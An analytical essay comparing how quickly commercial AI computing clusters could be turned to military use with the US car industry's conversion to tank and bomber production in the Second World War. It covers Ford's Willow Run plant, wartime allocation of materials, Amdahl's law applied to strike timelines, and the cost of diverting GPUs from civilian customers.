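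Several writers make parts of this argument. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says the hardware behind the cloud is as essential to national security as shipyards and car assembly lines once were. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* proposes a national AI consortium modelled partly on the War Production Board of 1942. In *Blocking the construction of data centers is a national security risk*, the retired general Deptula calls data centers foundational to American military power. Ma quotes him as expecting the nation with the best data infrastructure to have a "decisive advantage".

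These writers mostly argue that compute matters, not that it converts quickly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute even warns that compute has little surge capacity and takes a long time to resupply. Herzinger (2026), in *Gathering Clouds*, gives better evidence on speed, pointing out that cloud companies moved work out of the Gulf after Iran's strikes, which nobody could do with a bombed factory. Herzinger is Microsoft's defence policy lead for Asia and acknowledges his commercial interest. His example is still good, although some of Amazon's customers permanently lost data.

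During the war with Iran, daily use of the Maven targeting system rose about 45-fold, to a peak of 20 billion tokens, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants a reserve of commercial compute modelled on the airlines' reserve. If each GPU processes 2,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time, as assumed earlier, that peak would need only about 230 GPUs, or 1,600 on much slower hardware. If SCSP's figure is right, the military's use of AI grew far faster than any wartime factory's output, and it didn't need to convert a large cluster.

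### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the most famous example of a car company switching to weapons production. The government first asked Ford to make parts for the B-24, a four-engined bomber. Ford offered to build complete aircraft on a moving assembly line, as it did with cars. Its production chief, Charles Sorensen, promised one an hour, which established aircraft makers thought was absurd.

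The army sent Ford letters of intent in February 1941. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, puts the start of construction in March, while *Chronology*, a timeline of wartime policy, puts Ford's groundbreaking on April 18. Most of the dates and figures below come from the museum.

| Date | Progress at Willow Run |
|---|---|
| Spring 1941 | Construction starts on farmland |
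| September 1941 | Finished parts of the plant begin production |
| 1942 | 56 bombers in the whole year |
| January 1943 | 37 in the month |
| April 1943 | 146 in the month |
| November 3, 1943 | The 1,000th bomber |
| April 1944 | 453 in the month, or one every 63 working minutes |
| September 1944 | The 6,000th, probably counting kits for assembly elsewhere |
| June 1945 | Production ends after 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits |

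Ford took three years to keep Sorensen's promise. The United States had been at war for almost two years when Ford built its 1,000th bomber, and more than four-fifths of the bombers came after that.

Design changes caused much of the delay. Ford's method relied on special tools that made the same part thousands of times, so a small change to the aircraft could require new drawings, new tools and a rearranged line. Wanek counts 372 changes to the original B-24 design, which took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Ford eventually built the bombers in batches, finishing a run of the old version while it prepared the line for the new version.

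Labour was the other big problem. The plant was 35 miles from Detroit, with no highway or streetcar line when it opened, and at its peak it needed more than 42,000 people. Many had never worked on an aircraft, so Ford ran classrooms inside the plant. Private bus companies made 130 trips a day from Detroit, and the government built dormitories for 3,000 workers and homes for 2,500 families. Turnover was still high because people found better jobs in the city, and by early 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run".

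Ford made its bombers at Willow Run, a new factory, rather than in a converted car plant. This was common. Wanek reports that in October 1941 car companies planned to do 62% of their defence work in new plants that the government paid for. Existing plants could make jeeps and trucks easily enough, but they were mostly unsuitable for tanks and bombers. The car companies mainly contributed engineers, managers and experience of mass production. With AI clusters, a government wants the buildings and machines, and the companies' staff may know very little about war.

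### How wartime boards divided scarce materials

Even a finished factory needed steel, copper and aluminium, and car makers were still using huge amounts of them in 1941. Early mobilisation agencies had to negotiate cuts in car production. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led the government's production effort, persuaded the industry to accept a 20% cut from a record year. A rival agency then announced a 50% cut without consulting him, and the two settled on 43%. At its first meeting, the War Production Board, created in January 1942, simply ordered companies to stop making cars once they had met that month's quotas.

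Factory owners also had reason to understate how much they could convert. Estimates of how much of the car industry's plant could switch to war work ranged from 15% to 50%, and the industry's own estimates were near the low end. Car makers became more optimistic once they could no longer build cars. A cloud company that was asked how many GPUs it could spare would have the same incentive to understate the number.

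The first system for sharing out materials used priority ratings, so a factory with a high rating got its steel before one with a low rating. But the ratings didn't increase the supply of steel. If mills could supply 100 tons and the military gave top ratings to orders for 140, some of those factories had to wait, and others might get their steel and then wait for copper. The president of Chrysler complained that the value of his tank plant's priorities had melted away "like snow on a hot day".

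In 1942 the board asked every manufacturer to apply for materials each quarter, which produced too much paperwork. The Controlled Materials Plan replaced that system in 1943. Officials estimated the national supply of each material and gave each armed service a fixed quantity to divide among its contractors, so the total promised now matched the supply.

The United States kept part of this system for the Korean War. Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* explains that President Truman presented the 1950 Act as a continuation of the wartime powers. Four of its seven titles expired in 1953, ending the government's powers to requisition property, settle labour disputes, and control wages, prices and credit. The Act still provides the priority and allocation powers, as well as money to expand production. In the early years of this funding, American aluminium output doubled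 from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954.

Priority ratings are now routine. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, according to Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*. However, the United States no longer has anything like the War Production Board. The Federal Emergency Management Agency is supposed to coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, but Cecire describes its role in practice as largely incidental.

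If the navy, the NSA and the weapons laboratories all sent urgent orders to the same few cloud companies, priority ratings alone would do little to settle whose jobs ran first, and someone would have to divide the GPU-hours among the three. That should be easier than dividing steel, because the software that assigns jobs to GPUs already measures how much each customer uses.

### Where the comparison holds

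| | Car industry, 1940–44 | AI clusters now |
|---|---|---|
| Retooling | Mostly new plants for tanks and bombers; 6 to 12 months for machine tools | New software for open work; about a year of building and approvals for secret work |
| Skilled staff | Tens of thousands of new workers at one plant | Far fewer, already on site, but many may lack clearances |
| Secrecy | Companies could split the work into parts | The chips must read the secrets |
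| Supply of parts | Mostly American, with severe shortages | Chips and memory mostly from Asia |
| Expansion | Tank output grew about 90-fold in three years | A huge existing stock, but imported chips for any growth |
| Product | Weapons | Information, software and AI models |

Computing clusters can be converted to war work much faster than factories were if the work is unclassified and the software already runs on the chips. Much of that advantage disappears when the work is secret. By the earlier estimates, an uncleared company would need 12.5 months to open the first hall of its cluster for secret work. Chrysler started building its Detroit Tank Arsenal in September 1940 and finished it the following April. Clearing a data hall could therefore take longer than building a tank factory, although the hall could work at full speed on its first day, while Chrysler still had to learn to make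 tanks after its factory was finished.

From 1938 the army prepared companies for war production by giving them small "educational orders" to teach them how to make a weapon. Winchester estimated that one of these orders let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. Small classified contracts could prepare a cloud company in much the same way, by getting its staff and buildings cleared before a war.

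Secrecy is the biggest difference between AI computing clusters and wartime factories. Ford divided the B-24 into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, and a worker could rivet a wing without knowing which city the bomber would attack. Car companies also shared patents and trade secrets with one another, and by July 1943 more than 22,000 companies were taking part in the industry's defence contracts. Most intelligence work can't be spread out like that, because every GPU that summarises intercepted calls has to process their contents.

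In November 1942, more than 10,000 tanks stood unfinished for lack of steel tracks, much as a shortage of memory can hold up GPU production. American factories made most of what a tank needed, and the US government could order them to make more, but it has no such power over a chip factory in Taiwan.

Expansion is harder to judge. The United States built 331 tanks in 1940, about 4,000 in 1941, nearly 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943, a roughly 89-fold increase in three years. The world's AI compute has been tripling every year, which is only 27-fold over the same period. But tank makers started with almost nothing, whereas the United States already has around 14 million H100-equivalents on its soil. The Pentagon could raise its share a hundredfold without new chips by taking capacity from other users.

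### Why faster analysis may not win battles

A tank can fire at the enemy, but an AI cluster produces information, which is useful only if somebody can act on it. Deptula's list of what future wars require includes long-range weapons, combat aircraft, space systems, missile defences and autonomous vehicles, with data infrastructure to connect them. A country that had only the data infrastructure would know a great deal about the war but would still lose, because it would lack the means to act on what it knew.

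Computer engineers have a formula, called Amdahl's law, for how much the whole of a task gains when one part becomes faster:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes from detecting a missile launcher to hitting it. Analysis takes 30 minutes, and approval, assigning an aircraft and flying to the target take the other 70. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes 3 minutes and the whole strike takes 73, a speedup of 1.37. Even instant analysis would leave 70 minutes, so no amount of compute could make the strike more than 1.43 times faster.

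The gains also shrink quickly. Once analysis takes only 3 of the 73 minutes, removing it would speed up the strike by only another 4%.

The speedup depends on p, which varies a lot between jobs. Planning an opening attack involves weeks of office work, so p is large. If planning takes three weeks out of four, instant planning would make the preparation four times faster. This fits the account of the Iran war in which Maven and Claude reportedly cut weeks of planning to near real time. When the target is a launcher that will drive away in twenty minutes, most of the delay may be the missile's flight, so p would be small.

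The number of strikes per day can't exceed the capacity of the slowest stage. If software proposes 2,000 targets a day, analysts can check 800 and the air force can hit 430, then doubling the compute won't raise the number of strikes above 430. American and Israeli forces averaged about 430 strikes a day in the first month against Iran, but by July the Americans were reportedly short of targets.

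Munitions are an obvious limit in a longer war. Wanek judges that the American defence industry could not meet the demands of a prolonged large conflict. If so, faster targeting would mainly use up munitions sooner. More compute could still help if better analysis led commanders to choose targets more carefully and use fewer missiles for each result, but it doesn't guarantee better analysis.

The same objection applied to factories. By 1943 American plants could build 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the army had cut its requirements, and four of the 16 plants closed. The government also cut its orders for B-24s just as Ford was preparing to make 650 a month. Surplus tanks could be stored until crews were ready, but unused GPU-hours can't be saved for later, and a list of launcher positions is nearly useless a day after it is made.

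### Can compute loosen the other bottlenecks?

The best reply is that, besides analysis, compute may also help design weapons, run factories, break into enemy networks and improve AI itself. If so, it could shorten the other 70 minutes and increase the supply of missiles.

Ford's B-24 plant at Willow Run offers some support for this. The bomber's previous maker built a temporary frame to hold each centre wing section during assembly, which took 250 hours of labour. Ford's engineers designed a permanent frame that cranes could load and unload, and the job took one hour. If AI models helped engineers find a few improvements like that for making rocket motors or explosives, a modest amount of compute could be worth more than thousands of extra target reports.

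The 372 design changes at the same plant took 338,000 hours of labour, of which engineering was only 14%. By Amdahl's law, an AI system that did all the engineering instantly would have made the work only 1.17 times faster, measured in labour hours, because people would still have had to rebuild the tools. For a later change to the nose turret, engineering was 20% of the hours, and the maximum speedup was 1.26 times. Modern factories can reprogram some of their machines, so physical retooling may be a smaller share of the work today, but a data center can't supply materials a factory lacks, such as propellant for missiles.

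Faster computing would help cyber operations much more, because most of the work is digital from start to finish. If finding a flaw and writing the attack took 80% of the time, which is an assumed figure, instant computing would make an operation five times faster. The attacker would still need a way into the target and permission to act. Faster computing would also help with retraining models. CSET's *The US Military Needs a Commercial Backup Plan* quotes Katie Caroll, a fellow at the Georgetown think tank, as saying that access to commercial GPUs could mean retraining a critical model in days instead of weeks. That would greatly help a drone unit whose software had just stopped recognising the enemy's vehicles, provided the unit still had drones.

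AI research could have the widest effect, since a better model would help with all the other tasks. It is also the slowest to help, because researchers need months of experiments and training before anyone can use the result. This point therefore applies mainly to a war that lasts for years.

So far there is little evidence that AI is loosening bottlenecks across the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) believes that AI is starting to raise American productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large". National averages can miss a breakthrough in one arms factory, and effects often lag behind the technology. Still, if borrowed clusters multiplied missile production within a year or two of a war starting, they would achieve something that hasn't yet happened in civilian manufacturing, where companies have had strong reasons to try. The case for using clusters in wartime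 is convincing for cyber operations and for retraining models, but speculative for factories.

### What civilians would lose

When the War Production Board stopped car production, Americans kept driving the cars they had, so most of them felt the loss gradually. A company that rents GPUs would lose its service as soon as the military took them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with modern Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. A site with 100,000 GPUs needs about 150 megawatts, so it would earn around $300 million a month, or $3,000 per GPU. That gives a rough price for diverting it:

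| Diversion | GPU-months lost to civilians | Rental value |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the whole site to convert it (14.5 months) | 1,450,000 | $4.4 billion |
| Converting it one hall at a time | 400,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Using all 100,000 GPUs for a year | 1,200,000 | $3.6 billion |

The first two rows cover only the conversion and are based on the earlier timetable for an owner without clearances. The military's later use of the site would add to their figures.

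A bill of $3.6 billion is about a hundredth of 1% of the American economy. The 100,000 GPUs would be less than 2% of the country's AI compute, and most of the military jobs described so far need no more than that. The car industry gave up its entire civilian output, whereas diverting these GPUs would be a serious problem for one company and its customers and hardly noticeable to everyone else.

Rental value understates the harm in some cases. A hospital or a bank may depend on a service worth far more to it than the rent, and an AI developer may fall behind competitors while its training run is paused. Arms manufacturers also use commercial AI, so if the Pentagon took the GPUs that a missile company's engineers relied on, it could slow the production it most needed. Planners ought to find out who a cluster's customers are before choosing it.

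Taking half of the country's AI compute would cost about $100 billion a year in lost rent at the same prices, and prices would rise as everyone else bid for what was left. AI shares would presumably fall too. Furman estimates that the data center boom and the rise in share prices that came with it have together raised American GDP by about 0.6%, and warns that much of this could vanish along with the stock market gains. No known military job needs half the country's compute, so a government would have little reason to take that much unless it expected a decisive advance in AI itself.

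### A building boom that runs on imports

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the construction of AI data centers one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations in history. In June they estimated American technology companies' spending for 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of GDP. By November Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expected around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. The whole American military never received more than 1.5% of GDP in any year from 1931 to 1938, but received around 40% at the height of the Second World War.

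Much of that money goes abroad, so the sums overstate the domestic industry that could expand in a war. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center and that Asian factories make much of it. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the construction boom and found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is imported. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) similarly finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

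GDP measures what a country produces, not how well its machines work. A GPU made in Taiwan and installed in Memphis is as useful to the Pentagon as one made in Arizona, so the import figures don't weaken the case for converting existing clusters. But they are a reason to doubt that the United States could overcome a shortage by manufacturing more, as it did in the 1940s.

In 1940 the US government set up the Defense Plant Corporation to pay for factories that companies wouldn't risk building themselves. About $767 million of its spending on army projects went to plants for car makers. It also bought machine tools in advance and kept a pool of them for contractors that ran short. A modern version could pay for data halls, power stations and spare transformers, and American builders have plenty of experience building the first two. But the data halls couldn't be used until chips arrived, and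 the chips might not arrive at all during a war over Taiwan.
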